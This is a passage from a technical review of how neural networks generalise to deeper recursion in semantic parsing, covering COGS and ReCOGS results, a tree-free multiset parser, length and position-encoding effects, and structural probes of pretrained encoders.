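If the ten depths in the two recursion tests are equally common, a model that could handle only depths 3 and 4 would score 20%, so the parser must have handled recursion well beyond those depths. It is less reliable than LeAR and the AM parser, which were almost perfect on these tests. Its results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 11 and 14 points.

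The figures for T5 come from another study and differ from those in the 2022 comparisons. That study also used logical forms without variables, so the test was not quite the same, but the gap in accuracy between T5 and the new parser is too large for this to matter much. Size does not explain the gap either, since each stage of the new parser has about 125 million parameters, nearly all in RoBERTa, while T5 has 220 million. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* also cites a finding that transformers with up to 32 layers scored near 0% on tests of this kind.

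On deeper sentences, most of the errors come from the ordering stage. For sentences with deeper clauses, the tagging stage got the complete set of tokens right 97% of the time, and the ordering stage put 82% of those sets in the right order. For sentences with more prepositional phrases, the figures were 99% and 85%. Both stages had trouble when prepositional phrases modified subjects, with the right tokens in 50% of cases and the right order in only 11% of those.

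Lindemann and colleagues also tried BART as the ordering stage. It received the sentence and the predicted tokens and had to use every token exactly once. It scored 17% on clauses and 16% on prepositional phrases when the order of conjuncts was ignored. Its output was as long as the token list, which was almost always right, so it could hardly ever fail by stopping too early. Having the right tokens and length is therefore not enough, and the jumps must contribute a lot. The researchers point out that variable numbers absent from training may have put BART at a disadvantage.

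### Doubling a string

In another experiment, the task was to write a string twice, so that *abc* becomes *abcabc*. The models trained on 4,000 strings of 5 to 10 symbols and were tested on strings of up to 20. An LSTM and a transformer did almost perfectly on strings of 11 symbols, but their accuracy dropped quickly after that. The new parser remained accurate on much longer strings. It used a small LSTM instead of RoBERTa, so pretraining could not have helped.

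The parser can solve this task by tagging each symbol with two copies of that symbol. It then visits all the first copies from left to right, jumps back to the beginning, and visits all the second copies.

Many tree-based parsers cannot represent doubling for strings of every length because they rely on synchronous context-free grammars. These grammars build matching trees for the input and the output, and each phrase of the input corresponds to one continuous stretch of the output. But when *abc* is doubled to *abcabc*, the part *ab* corresponds to two stretches with a *c* between them.

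The experiment therefore shows that the parser can generalise where an ordinary tree would not help. But it isn't evidence about recursion, because the longer strings aren't nested any more deeply.

### Longer requests in real data

COGS consists of artificial sentences, so Lindemann and colleagues also used two sets of real requests. ATIS pairs questions about flights with database queries. Okapi pairs requests about calendars, documents and email with commands for software, and its data are noisy because crowd workers wrote them. In both sets, the test queries had more conditions than the training queries.

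They compared the parser with BART and with their own previous model, described in *Compositional Generalisation with Structured Reordering and Fertility Layers* (2022). That model first decides how many copies of each word to make, then uses a tree to reorder the copies. At each node, it can keep two neighbouring blocks in place or swap them. This allows only 22 of the 24 possible orders of four items, and it rules out some orders that COGS needs.

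The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Model | ATIS, same lengths | ATIS, longer | Calendar, longer | Documents, longer | Email, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 87 | 19 | 37 | 1 | 21 |
| Previous model, with tree | 68 | 30 | 57 | 36 | 44 |
| New parser | 77 | 41 | 74 | 58 | 61 |
| New parser without RoBERTa | 74 | 39 | 66 | 41 | 48 |

BART was best on ATIS queries like those in training but much worse on longer ones. The fairest comparison between the new parser and the previous model leaves out RoBERTa, because the previous model had no pretrained encoder. In that comparison, the new parser scored 4 to 9 points higher on the longer queries. It also trained on ATIS in about two hours, while the previous model took up to twelve. Dropping the tree therefore did no harm here, though the two models also differ in other ways.

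On the longer ATIS queries, the tagging stage was the weak point. It found the right tokens only 42% of the time, but when it did, their order was right in 98% of cases. Real questions can express the same condition in many ways, while COGS has a small, regular vocabulary.

In the 2025 thesis, Lindemann uses the runs without RoBERTa to answer the objection that the encoder might supply a hidden tree. These runs only partly answer it, because their tests add conditions instead of levels of nesting, and all the COGS results on deeper recursion used RoBERTa.

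### Structure that isn't a tree

The parser has strong built-in assumptions even without a tree:

- Every output token belongs to a word, so longer sentences automatically get longer logical forms.
- The ordering stage uses each token exactly once and can't repeat or omit a clause.
- Jumps favour the nearest match, which suits COGS because a new phrase or clause always attaches to something nearby.
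- Variable numbers come directly from word positions.

The lexicon is less important for recursion. Without it, average accuracy fell by 8 points on clauses and 3 on prepositional phrases, and results varied more between runs. The experiments do not test the other assumptions one at a time.

The jumps largely follow the links of a dependency tree, which connects each word directly to the words that depend on it. For the example sentence, such a tree links "said" to "Emma" and "knew", "knew" to "Noah" and "saw", "saw" to "Lucas" and "danced", "danced" to "cat", and "cat" to "the". The correct order contains a jump for each of these eight links. Of the other four jumps between different words, three go from a name back to its verb, and one goes from "cat" to "said", two words with no direct grammatical relation.

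One could therefore recover the whole tree from the jumps. But the same is true of any model that produces the correct logical form, because an expression such as say.ccomp(x1, x4) encodes that "knew" depends on "said". A match between jumps and dependencies shows only that the output contains the tree's information, not that the parser used a tree to produce it.

Lindemann compares the two stages to those of a tree-based parser, which also assigns a fragment to each word before linking the fragments. But the new parser doesn't require the links to form a tree. It also never combines two parts into a phrase with its own vector or meaning, and its jump scores depend only on individual tokens and the words they come from. The parser therefore has no explicit tree structure as defined here, although the idea of scoring pairs of words comes partly from dependency parsing.

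The preference for near matches may not help with centre embedding. In "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held", the subject of "held" is "cat", but "dog" is nearer. The SLOG comparison included the AM parser but not this parser, so the evidence that it handles deeper recursion comes only from the two easier kinds of sentence in COGS.

### The problem with subjects

The parser usually failed when a prepositional phrase described the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". Even when scoring ignored the order of conjuncts, it did far worse on this test than LeAR and the AM parser.

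This seems to favor trees, because "the cake on the table" forms the same phrase in any position. A parser that builds the phrase first can use it as a subject or an object, but the new parser doesn't represent the phrase as a unit. In active training sentences, the subject is typically the nearest noun to the left of the verb. In the test sentence, that noun is "table", so a parser that prefers near matches could easily pick the wrong subject.

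But the network that Wei trained with targets from parse trees learned to follow trees to greater depths and still failed on subjects. It was always right when a prepositional phrase modified an indirect object and always wrong when the phrase modified a subject. Wei attributes the failure to the training data, where modifiers occur only to the right of the verb. LLaMA, which has no built-in tree, scored 29% on the same subject test.

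Deeper recursion repeats combinations that appeared in training, while moving a phrase into subject position creates a new one. The new parser's poor result on subjects is therefore evidence that it has not learned a general notion of a noun phrase. This doesn't undermine its result on recursion, because the parser evidently didn't need that notion to handle greater depth.

### Later work

The paper by Lindemann and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A few months later, Petit, Corro and Yvon (2023), in *Structural generalization in COGS*, presented another parser that works without a tree. It produces a graph in three steps:

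1. It assigns at most one concept to each word, such as *know* to "knew".
2. It predicts which roles each concept needs others to fill and which roles it fills itself. "Knew" needs an agent and a clause, and also serves as the clause of "said".
3. It matches needs with suitable words so that the total score is as high as possible.

In the second step, the parser must make the number of words that fill each role equal the number of slots for that role. The example sentence needs four agents ("Emma", "Noah", "Lucas" and "cat") and three clauses ("knew", "saw" and "danced"). This still leaves 4! × 3! = 144 possible matchings, so the parser has to use the scores to pick the right one.

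The graph doesn't have to be a tree. In "The cat liked that Emma preferred to walk", Emma is the agent of both preferring and walking, so two links lead to the same node. According to Lindemann, this parser handled the deeper recursion in COGS perfectly. If so, the 2023 multiset parser's errors come from its particular design rather than from the lack of a tree.

Petit and colleagues still conclude that structural constraints are important. Their parser also needed a training schedule that froze parts of the network early. The validation sentences resembled the training sentences, so performance on them did not show when the network began to overfit.

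Both parsers are specialised for translating sentences into formal meanings. Lindemann notes that the supply-and-demand rules would be hard to apply to tasks whose output is ordinary text. The multiset parser has a similar limit, because predicting each token count independently would not work for writing a summary. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov instead gave an ordinary transformer extra pretraining, partly because specialised designs are hard to train and need changes for each new kind of task.

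*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for success. It defines structural generalisation as applying a finite set of rules correctly to every new combination, wherever that ability comes from. It adds that a system with the rules programmed in can do this trivially, so the interesting question is whether a network can learn the rules from limited data. A parser that gets 79% of deeper clauses right does not meet this standard, but the definition doesn't require a tree.

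Lindemann is also cautious about the 2023 result, calling it "a single observation on a synthetic corpus" and suggesting a test on natural language.

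## How much of the failure comes from length, word position and output format?

"Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" has depth 2 and nine words. Its COGS logical form has 68 symbols, counting every bracket and underscore. Each further clause, such as "that Lucas saw", adds three words and 24 symbols, so at depth 12 there are 39 words and 308 symbols. A model may fail on such a sentence because of its depth, but other things have changed too:

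- Length: small error rates add up over a long output. If a decoder gets each symbol right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, it will write 93% of 68-symbol forms correctly, but only 73% of 308-symbol forms. A test can avoid this by using the same length at every depth.
- Word position: "danced" moves from position 8 to position 38. If a transformer learns a separate vector for each position, the vectors for positions absent from training are still random. Training can include long sentences without deep nesting, or the model can use distances between words instead.
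- Variable numbers: COGS numbers variables by word position, so the output must contain x38. If 38 never occurs in the training outputs, the decoder learns only that it is never the right symbol. A test can number variables at random and accept any consistent renaming.
- Stopping: the decoder has to choose a special end symbol, which came much earlier in training. A test can supply the correct length or ask for one answer per word.
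- Notation: exact matching rejects a correct meaning if its parts are in a different order. A test can compare meanings instead.

### Rewriting the logical forms

In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts changed the COGS data step by step. They trained an LSTM and a two-layer transformer from scratch after each change.

The first change, deleting the "x" and the underscore from variable names, raised the transformer's accuracy from 74% to 92% on names that move from subject to object, but brought no significant improvement on new structures. In the training data, a comma comes before "x" 44,846 times but before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times, so a decoder can easily write "x" where a name belongs.

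Wu and colleagues next joined existing training sentences into longer ones and renumbered the variables. For example, if "Ava saw a ball" follows the sentence about Emma, "saw" gets a number above 9 instead of 1. The joined examples contain later positions, higher numbers and longer outputs, but no deeper nesting. Trained with up to 3,072 of these examples, both networks far surpassed the best earlier transformer-based results on the recursion tests. Wu and colleagues conclude that the networks had failed on nested clauses largely because the training data lacked long sequences.

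The joined sentences change length, positions and numbers together, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters most. Better position encoding alone is unlikely to be enough, because T5 already uses distances between words and still scored 0% on deeper clauses.

A third set of changes was aimed at phrases on subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of their sentences, inserted the filler word "um", or added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship". The table shows the transformer's accuracy in percent:

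| Training data | Clauses | Prepositional phrases | Phrase on subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.4 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Some objects moved to the front | 0.5 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| The same, with filler words | 1.3 | 9.1 | 20.5 |
| "Painting" phrases added | 4.2 | 10.2 | 24.7 |
| "Painting" phrases with a familiar label | 3.8 | 9.9 | 82.7 |

These changes hardly affected recursion. One to three filler words shift a sentence only slightly, whereas "danced" moves 30 positions between depths 2 and 12. The high score in the last row should also be read with some caution, because the added phrases are attached to subjects too, so the model no longer has to infer that a subject can have a modifier.

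The final ReCOGS dataset combines several of these changes and uses random variable numbers. "A cat smiled" becomes, for example:

`cat(31); smile(8) AND agent(8,31)`

An answer counts as correct if consistently renaming its variables and reordering its parts can make it match the reference. Random numbers made the task harder because a model can no longer use word positions to choose them, so Wu and colleagues also made an easier version, ReCOGS_pos, which keeps the position numbers.

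Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, trained a transformer 20 times on the easier version. Its accuracy averaged 52% on deeper clauses, 40% on deeper prepositional phrases and 20% on phrases attached to subjects. The revisions thus turned near-total failure on recursion into partial success.

Another revision of COGS, by Qiu and colleagues, removes variables altogether. In this version, the logical form of "A zebra needed to walk" is

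`need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`

which could also mean that one zebra needs another to walk. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the high scores on this version partly illusory. Even without variables, T5 got most of the deeper sentences wrong in the comparison with the multiset parser, so unfamiliar variable numbers can't be the whole explanation.

### Position encoding and training time

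Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised a transformer's overall COGS score from 35% to 81% without changing the test. Training for longer raised the score to 65%, and changes to other settings accounted for the remaining gain. The original researchers had stopped training once results on validation sentences no longer improved, but these sentences resembled the training data, and almost any model soon gets nearly all of them right.

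Validation scores also did not reveal differences between settings. Csordás and colleagues tried two ways of scaling the word and position vectors. Both gave 100% on validation, but they gave 62% and 80% on the generalisation tests. In the original setup, changing only the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced the final score to 2.5%. A difference between two architectures can therefore come partly from how the researchers trained them. Csordás and colleagues had to use the generalisation tests to discover this, and they recommend separate validation sets for new structures.

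However, none of the improvement came from recursion. According to figures that Yao and Koller collected, the 81% model averaged 95% on the 18 tests of known structures with new words but scored 0% on all three structural tests. Using distances instead of absolute positions made almost no difference to its overall score.

Encoding the distances between words, instead of their absolute positions, helped with long outputs on the command-translation test SCAN. Csordás and colleagues trained on outputs of up to 26 symbols and tested on longer ones. A looped transformer scored 21% with absolute positions and 100% with distances. When training stopped at 22 symbols, the version with distances scored only 20%. With that cutoff, about 80% of the test commands had the form "walk around left thrice", which was absent from training, and a better position encoding could not make up for the missing combination.

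*Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar contrast. When models were trained to add numbers with up to eight digits, using distances between tokens raised accuracy on nine- and ten-digit numbers from 0.5% to 98%. But the paper's improved sequence-to-sequence model for COGS, which also used distances and could copy words from the input, scored 0% on both recursion tests.

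### Knowing when to stop

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested whether learning when to end a sequence harms the rest of what a network learns. They trained some networks with an end-of-sequence symbol and others without one.

In one experiment, LSTMs read strings of two kinds of brackets and predicted which bracket should close next. The test strings were ten times as long as the training strings, but the maximum depth was the same. A prediction counted as correct if the right bracket received more than 80% of the probability given to closing brackets. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the distances between matching brackets:

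| Maximum depth | With end symbol | Without end symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 86 |
| 6 | 68 | 98 |
| 8 | 68 | 96 |

Training with the end symbol made the networks worse at a task that didn't involve stopping. Their hidden states changed steadily with position in the string. On longer strings, the states moved outside the range covered in training, and the networks tracked open brackets less reliably. The hidden states of networks trained without the symbol drifted much less.

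The effect was also large on SCAN. A transformer trained on outputs of up to 26 symbols scored 0% on longer ones. When Newman and colleagues blocked the end symbol and supplied the correct length, the same model scored 76%. A transformer trained without the end symbol reached 82% when given the correct length. However, leaving out the symbol brought no consistent benefit in German-to-English translation, and a network trained without it needs another way to end its output.

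Deciding when to end the output may also be a problem on COGS. Yao and Koller report that the main error on deeper recursion was that the decoder could not write long or deep enough outputs. But supplying the right length may not help much. When BART served as the ordering stage of the multiset parser, it almost always wrote outputs of the right length but still got most of the deeper sentences wrong.

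### One set of tags per word

Ontañón and colleagues avoided several of these problems by removing the decoder. Their model is a small transformer encoder without pretraining that gives every word five tags:

- the parent, meaning the word it depends on
- its role in relation to the parent, such as agent
- its category
- the determiner, if it is a noun
- the name of the verb, if it is a verb

In the sentence about Emma, "cat" should get "danced" as its parent and "agent" as its role. "Danced" should get "knew" as its parent, and "said" should have no parent. A program then converts the tags into a logical form. The model doesn't have to predict when to stop, because a longer sentence gets more tags. It can also select a parent by attention instead of writing the parent's number.

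The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | Prepositional phrases | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Best sequence-to-sequence version | 0 | 0 |
| Tagging, parent by position number | 14 | 0 |
| Tagging, parent by attention | 68 | 23 |

The two tagging models also differ in how they encode positions and whether their layers share weights, so the gain from 14% to 68% may not come from attention alone. Increasing the number of layers from two to six raised accuracy on prepositional phrases from 68% to 82%. Extra layers had helped sequence-to-sequence models little on COGS, which suggests that writing the output limited those models more than a lack of computation steps did. However, the six-layer model did much worse on verbs in new constructions.

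On deeper clauses, the most common error was to give the main verb a parent, often one more than 16 words away. The encoder treats all distances beyond 16 words as the same, so this failure comes at least partly from how it represents word positions.

When the parent tags are correct, they link all the content words into a dependency tree, and the links determine how the program combines the words. The model therefore learns from trees, but its design does not force it to produce one. If it makes "said" depend on "danced" in the sentence about Emma, the links form a loop, because "danced" depends on "knew" and "knew" depends on "said". The AM parser cannot make this mistake because it always selects a tree.

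The tags give the model no extra information about structure, because the logical forms contain the same dependencies in a format that is harder to produce. The result shows that an ordinary encoder can find the structure of many deeper phrases without combining their parts along a tree. But the model still has to describe that tree in its output, so the result does not show that a model can do without trees entirely.

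### A hand-written program without a tree

Bruns wrote a program for ReCOGS_pos by hand in RASP, a programming language limited to operations that a transformer can perform. A compiler can turn RASP programs into transformer weights.

The program first labels each word with its possible parts of speech and verb types. It then compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb and another noun phrase. A matching pattern shows which noun is the agent and which is the theme. No rule combines "the ball" and "in the bottle" into a larger noun phrase.

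The program runs once for each symbol of the logical form and counts what it has already written. For the sentence "John saw the ball in the bottle in the box on the floor", after writing two relations between nouns, the program looks for the third preposition, "on". The nouns on either side are "box" at position 9 and "floor" at position 12, so the next relation is nmod.on(9, 12). The same rule works for any number of phrases, because in COGS a phrase always describes the nearest noun on its left.

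It handles clauses in a similar loop. For "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", it writes the part about Emma, ignores those words, and then treats the rest as a new sentence, so it needs no stack.

It got all 1,000 test sentences right in each of the two recursion tests, up to depth 12, even when the output had to match symbol for symbol. It also scored 92% on sentences with phrases attached to subjects. Under one of its rules, it skips any noun that follows a preposition when looking for an agent, so in "The cake on the table burned" it picks "cake".

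This proves that neither recursion test in ReCOGS_pos requires a tree. A transformer can represent a complete solution for sentences up to a maximum length set by its position encoding. The proof doesn't extend to centre embedding, which COGS doesn't include, or to ordinary English, where a phrase can describe a noun other than the nearest one.

It also doesn't show that training would find such a solution. Bruns checked that the training data contain an example of every pattern, but a person chose the patterns and wrote the rules. The trained transformer scored only 40% and 52% on the recursion tests. Bruns attributes the difference to learning, but the trained transformer may have been too small for this solution. It had only two layers, and Bruns did not determine how many the program would need.

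The trained network's errors suggest that it also uses flat patterns. Bruns predicted that, without the rule about prepositions, a program like his would choose the noun closest to the verb. In 740 of the 765 cases he examined where the network's only error was naming the wrong agent, it had chosen that noun, for instance by writing that the table burned. Its partial success on deeper recursion is therefore unlikely to come from building phrases in a hidden tree.

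### What remains of the gap

This table compares LeAR, one of the tree-based parsers, with models and tests that remove some of the obstacles. It gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Test | Prepositional phrases | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeAR | COGS | 99 | 100 |
| Two-layer transformer | COGS | 8 | 0 |
| Two-layer transformer | ReCOGS_pos | 40 | 52 |
| Tagging, two layers | COGS | 68 | 23 |
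| Tagging, six layers | COGS | 82 | – |
| Hand-written program | ReCOGS_pos | 100 | 100 |

If LeAR did equally well on ReCOGS_pos, the transformer's disadvantage would shrink from 91 to 59 percentage points on prepositional phrases and from about 100 to 48 on clauses. By this rough estimate, the revisions remove a third of the gap on phrases and half of the gap on clauses. A gap also remains on SLOG. Even at familiar output lengths, and with scoring that ignores variable numbering and order, LLaMA got fewer than half of the deeper phrases and clauses right, while the AM parser made no errors.

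Part of the remaining gap comes from depth. Zhiyuan He's experiment with Boolean expressions suggested this, though it could not fully separate new depths from larger numbers of operators. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* has a cleaner test. Every input is a plan with 48 nested or separate subgoals and 194 symbols, whatever its depth. At each closing bracket, the network has to name the type of subgoal that ends there. Zhang and colleagues give it all the other symbols, so it cannot stop too early or be misled by its own mistakes. The depth it could handle still depended on the depth of its training plans.

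Models can also fail on very short inputs. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, a transformer trained on inputs of up to 12 symbols handled depths 0 and 1 but failed on the five-symbol input `((id))`. Training with deeper examples let it handle depths up to 7, but its accuracy on inputs of 100 symbols then dropped to about 75%.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tests length and depth separately, using expressions from the same generator. A model that wrote out its calculation as one continuous text got sharply worse as the calculation grew longer and steadily worse as the nesting grew deeper. But deeper expressions often need longer calculations, so the separate tests do not completely isolate depth.

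A model may not need a tree to overcome a real difficulty with depth, since the multiset parser closed most of the gap to LeAR without one. A tree also doesn't remove every other obstacle. The AM parser still needed information about word distances, and networks given the correct trees still had trouble with longer lists on ListOps.

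## Do pretrained encoders supply the tree implicitly?

The multiset parser has no tree in its design, but both of its stages use RoBERTa's word vectors. Lindemann and colleagues "do not exclude" that RoBERTa captures trees or something like them to a certain degree. If it does, the parser's results would still show that nobody has to build a tree into the network by hand, but not that a network can work without any tree structure.

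RoBERTa supplies trees implicitly only if its vectors contain a sentence's tree, the parser uses that tree, and the tree stays accurate on sentences nested more deeply than those in the COGS training set. Evidence about any one of these conditions is of little use in judging the other two.

RoBERTa could also help in ways unrelated to trees. It was pretrained on long passages of text, so it has trained vectors for late word positions that may be absent from the COGS training set.

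### Finding a tree in the word vectors

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests whether a simple calculation can recover a sentence's dependency tree from a network's word vectors. The probe works with distances in the tree. In "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", "Emma" is one link from "said" and four links from "cat", because the path to "cat" runs through "said", "knew" and "danced". *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that the distances between all the words in a sentence determine its tree, except for the direction of the links.

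The probe multiplies every word vector by a learned matrix B and measures the squared distance between the results:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training on sentences with known trees adjusts B to bring d as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the tree. The pretrained network doesn't change. For a new sentence, the probe predicts the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

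Squared distances suit trees because they can equal the number of links between two words. If each link is a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the path from "Emma" to "cat" takes one step along each of four vectors, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. A second probe uses the squared length ‖Bh‖² to predict how many links separate a word from the root. In each linked pair, the word further from the root depends on the other, so these predictions give the direction of the link.

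Hewitt and Manning tried the probes on newspaper sentences. The table shows the percentage of links and of roots that they identified correctly:

| Word vectors | Links | Roots |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, before it adds context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| ELMo's word vectors plus a random LSTM layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base | 79.8 | 88.0 |
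| BERT-large | 82.5 | 89.4 |

ELMo is a pretrained network of LSTMs. The version with a random layer combines information from neighbouring words without having learned how. It does better than the simple chain, so part of the probe's success comes from the words themselves and their neighbours. The gap of about 23 points between this version and BERT-large must come from pretraining.

The probe also found the tree in a small part of each vector. BERT-large represents each word with 1,024 numbers, but accuracy stopped improving once B's output reached between 64 and 128 numbers.

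Hewitt and Manning did not test RoBERTa, but its design and training task are similar to BERT's, so its vectors probably contain trees of similar quality. Such trees are not accurate enough for the parser. If 82.5% of links are right and errors are independent, a nine-word sentence gets a completely correct tree about 21% of the time. The multiset parser got 79% of the sentences with deeper clauses exactly right, and most of those are much longer than nine words. The comparison is rough because the 82.5% comes from newspaper sentences, which are more complicated than those in COGS. Lindemann and colleagues also trained RoBERTa further as part of their parser, which may have improved any trees it contained.

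### Does the tree survive at greater depth?

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) applied structural probes to BERT-large and two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained the probes on English sentences from the web, then sorted the test results by the distance between linked words and by the words' depth in the tree.

Accuracy fell with both. For words ten links below the root, the probe did no better than distances between the models' raw vectors, with no learned matrix. A word's predictability made little difference, which suggests that the probe does more than link words that often occur together. But Diego-Simón and colleagues cite evidence from *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) that probes trained on ordinary text do not carry over well to nonsense sentences, so familiar words may still help.

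Depth in a dependency tree is different from recursion depth, since even "the" in a simple sentence can be two or three links from the root. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore also generated sentences with one to three levels of centre embedding, such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". They checked whether the probe linked the innermost subject to its verb, here "fox" and "protects". These two words are always adjacent, so only the depth changes. Accuracy still dropped sharply as nesting increased.

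Another test used sentences with no nesting but with adverbs between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". Moving the subject three words away from the verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The probe therefore relies heavily on how close two words are.

These failures may come from the probe. Deep nesting is rare in the web sentences used to train it, so the matrix B may be poorly fitted to deep structures that the language models represent well. A network could also represent such structures in a form that a single matrix can't extract. Still, the results show that finding a tree in ordinary sentences with a probe isn't enough to assume that one is available at depth 12.

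An average over all links can also hide large differences between kinds of links. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores structural probes separately on 42 grammatical relations. Only a few relations matter for recursion in COGS, mainly those that link a verb to the clause it takes and a noun to the prepositional phrase that describes it.

### Information that a network does not use

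Hewitt acknowledges in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe can show only whether a model encodes syntax in a way the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax. The probe is trained on correct trees, and the model may never use the information the probe finds.

In one of the looped transformers Liang and colleagues examined, an intermediate result was still readable from its vector after the network could hardly use it. Similarly, a tree could be readable from RoBERTa's vectors without affecting which tokens the multiset parser chooses or how it orders them.

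Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, tested whether a transformer behaves like a network that builds phrases from the bottom up. In such a network, the vector for "red apples" depends only on these two words, whatever the rest of the sentence is. Murty and colleagues therefore compute each phrase's vector twice, once in the full sentence and once with attention to all other words blocked. The difference is

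1 − cos(v, v′)

where v is the vector in context, v′ is the vector without context, and cos is 1 if they point in the same direction. Each possible tree divides the sentence into a different set of phrases. The tree projection is the tree whose phrases have the smallest total difference, or the best one that a fast search can find. A comparison with random trees then shows how tree-like the transformer is. This comparison is necessary because a network that ignored context altogether would fit every tree equally well.

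One could build a tree network that gives every phrase its context-free vector v′. Its total error in imitating the transformer would equal the total difference, so the best possible tree network can't do worse.

Murty and colleagues trained eight transformer encoders from scratch on COGS, GeoQuery and a set of nested list operations. Seven of the eight became more tree-like during training. On COGS and the list operations, their tree projections also moved closer to the correct trees. A conventional probe missed most of this change. On COGS, its accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 of the 100,000 training steps, while the tree projections kept improving. The networks thus encoded much of the tree in their vectors well before they behaved like tree networks.

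The researchers also added noise to individual words. In six of the eight encoders, noise on a word affected other words in the same phrase more than equally distant words outside it. The effect disappeared when they used random trees to define the phrases. This test changes the input and measures the result, so it is better evidence of how the network works than a probe is.

Encoders that were more tree-like tended to do better on the generalisation tests of COGS and GeoQuery. Tree-likeness predicted these scores better than accuracy on familiar kinds of input did. But most of the tests in COGS involve no new structures, so the correlation is weak evidence about recursion. Murty and colleagues also used the correct trees to choose the layer from which they block attention, which probably makes the agreement with those trees look somewhat better than it is.

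Murty and colleagues trained encoders to fill in hidden words, as RoBERTa was trained to do, using COGS and GeoQuery. The encoders' tree projections did not move closer to the correct trees, but these datasets are tiny compared with RoBERTa's training text.

A perfectly tree-like encoder, in which a phrase's vector depends only on the words inside it, would be useless to the multiset parser. In "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", the tagging stage has to give "knew" an extra copy of its number because "knew" heads the clause that "said" takes. The vector for "knew" must therefore depend on "said", which is outside its clause. If RoBERTa supplies something like a tree, it is more likely to be information about which word depends on which than a set of phrases with fixed meanings.

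### Choosing a rule based on structure

Another way to look for tree-like behaviour is to train a network on examples that fit two different rules and see which rule it applies to new sentences. In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) did this with two tasks.

One task was to turn statements into questions. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?", which fits both a linear rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a hierarchical rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ on "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" The training data had no questions on which the rules differ.

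The other task was to change past tense to present tense. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra". A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", would write "swim".

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies each of nine recurrent networks that read from left to right. Two of the nine designs tended toward the hierarchical rule for questions, but all nine tended toward the linear rule for tenses. So did an LSTM whose design encourages it to form trees by itself. Only a network that used the correct trees both to read the input and to write the output tended toward the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It got 69% of the new questions completely right, while the others got almost none.

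Two controls tested the tree's information and the tree-shaped network separately. As with BART on COGS, supplying the correct tree as brackets in the text was not enough to make a left-to-right network prefer the hierarchical rule. Building the network around trees that always branch to the right didn't produce that preference either.

When McCoy and colleagues trained the tree-structured network on examples that clearly followed the linear rule, it learned that rule almost perfectly. The tree therefore gave the network an inductive bias toward the hierarchical rule, and suitable data could override that bias.

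These networks had no pretraining. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, repeated the question task with pretrained transformers and added a task of turning active sentences into passive ones. There, the linear rule moves the second noun phrase to the front and the hierarchical rule moves the object. For "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail", only the hierarchical rule puts "her quail" first. The table shows how often each model moved the right word in the English tests, in percent:

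| Model | Pretrained | Questions | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 11 | 5 |
| Transformer | No | 7 | 4 |
| T5 | Yes | 87 | 100 |
| Multilingual T5 | Yes | 99 | 100 |
| BART | Yes | 96 | 100 |
| Multilingual BART | Yes | 59 | 80 |

The pretrained models have no built-in tree and received no parses, so they must have acquired the preference from ordinary text. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that RoBERTa can learn hierarchical generalisations from text, though many of these require a great deal of training text.

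Pretraining on ordinary text isn't always necessary. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers with four or six layers from scratch to predict the next word in the data for McCoy and colleagues' tasks. They report that earlier work by Ahuja and colleagues linked hierarchical generalisation to the training objective and found that the two rules can coexist in one network and compete during training. Qin and colleagues asked how the data affect the outcome.

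In the question task, the training data also contained statements that the network only had to copy. When none of these statements had centre-embedded clauses, all 50 training runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of them had such clauses, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", most runs learned it. In such sentences, the nearest noun or verb is often the wrong one to rely on, so a network that tracks the structure can predict the next word better.

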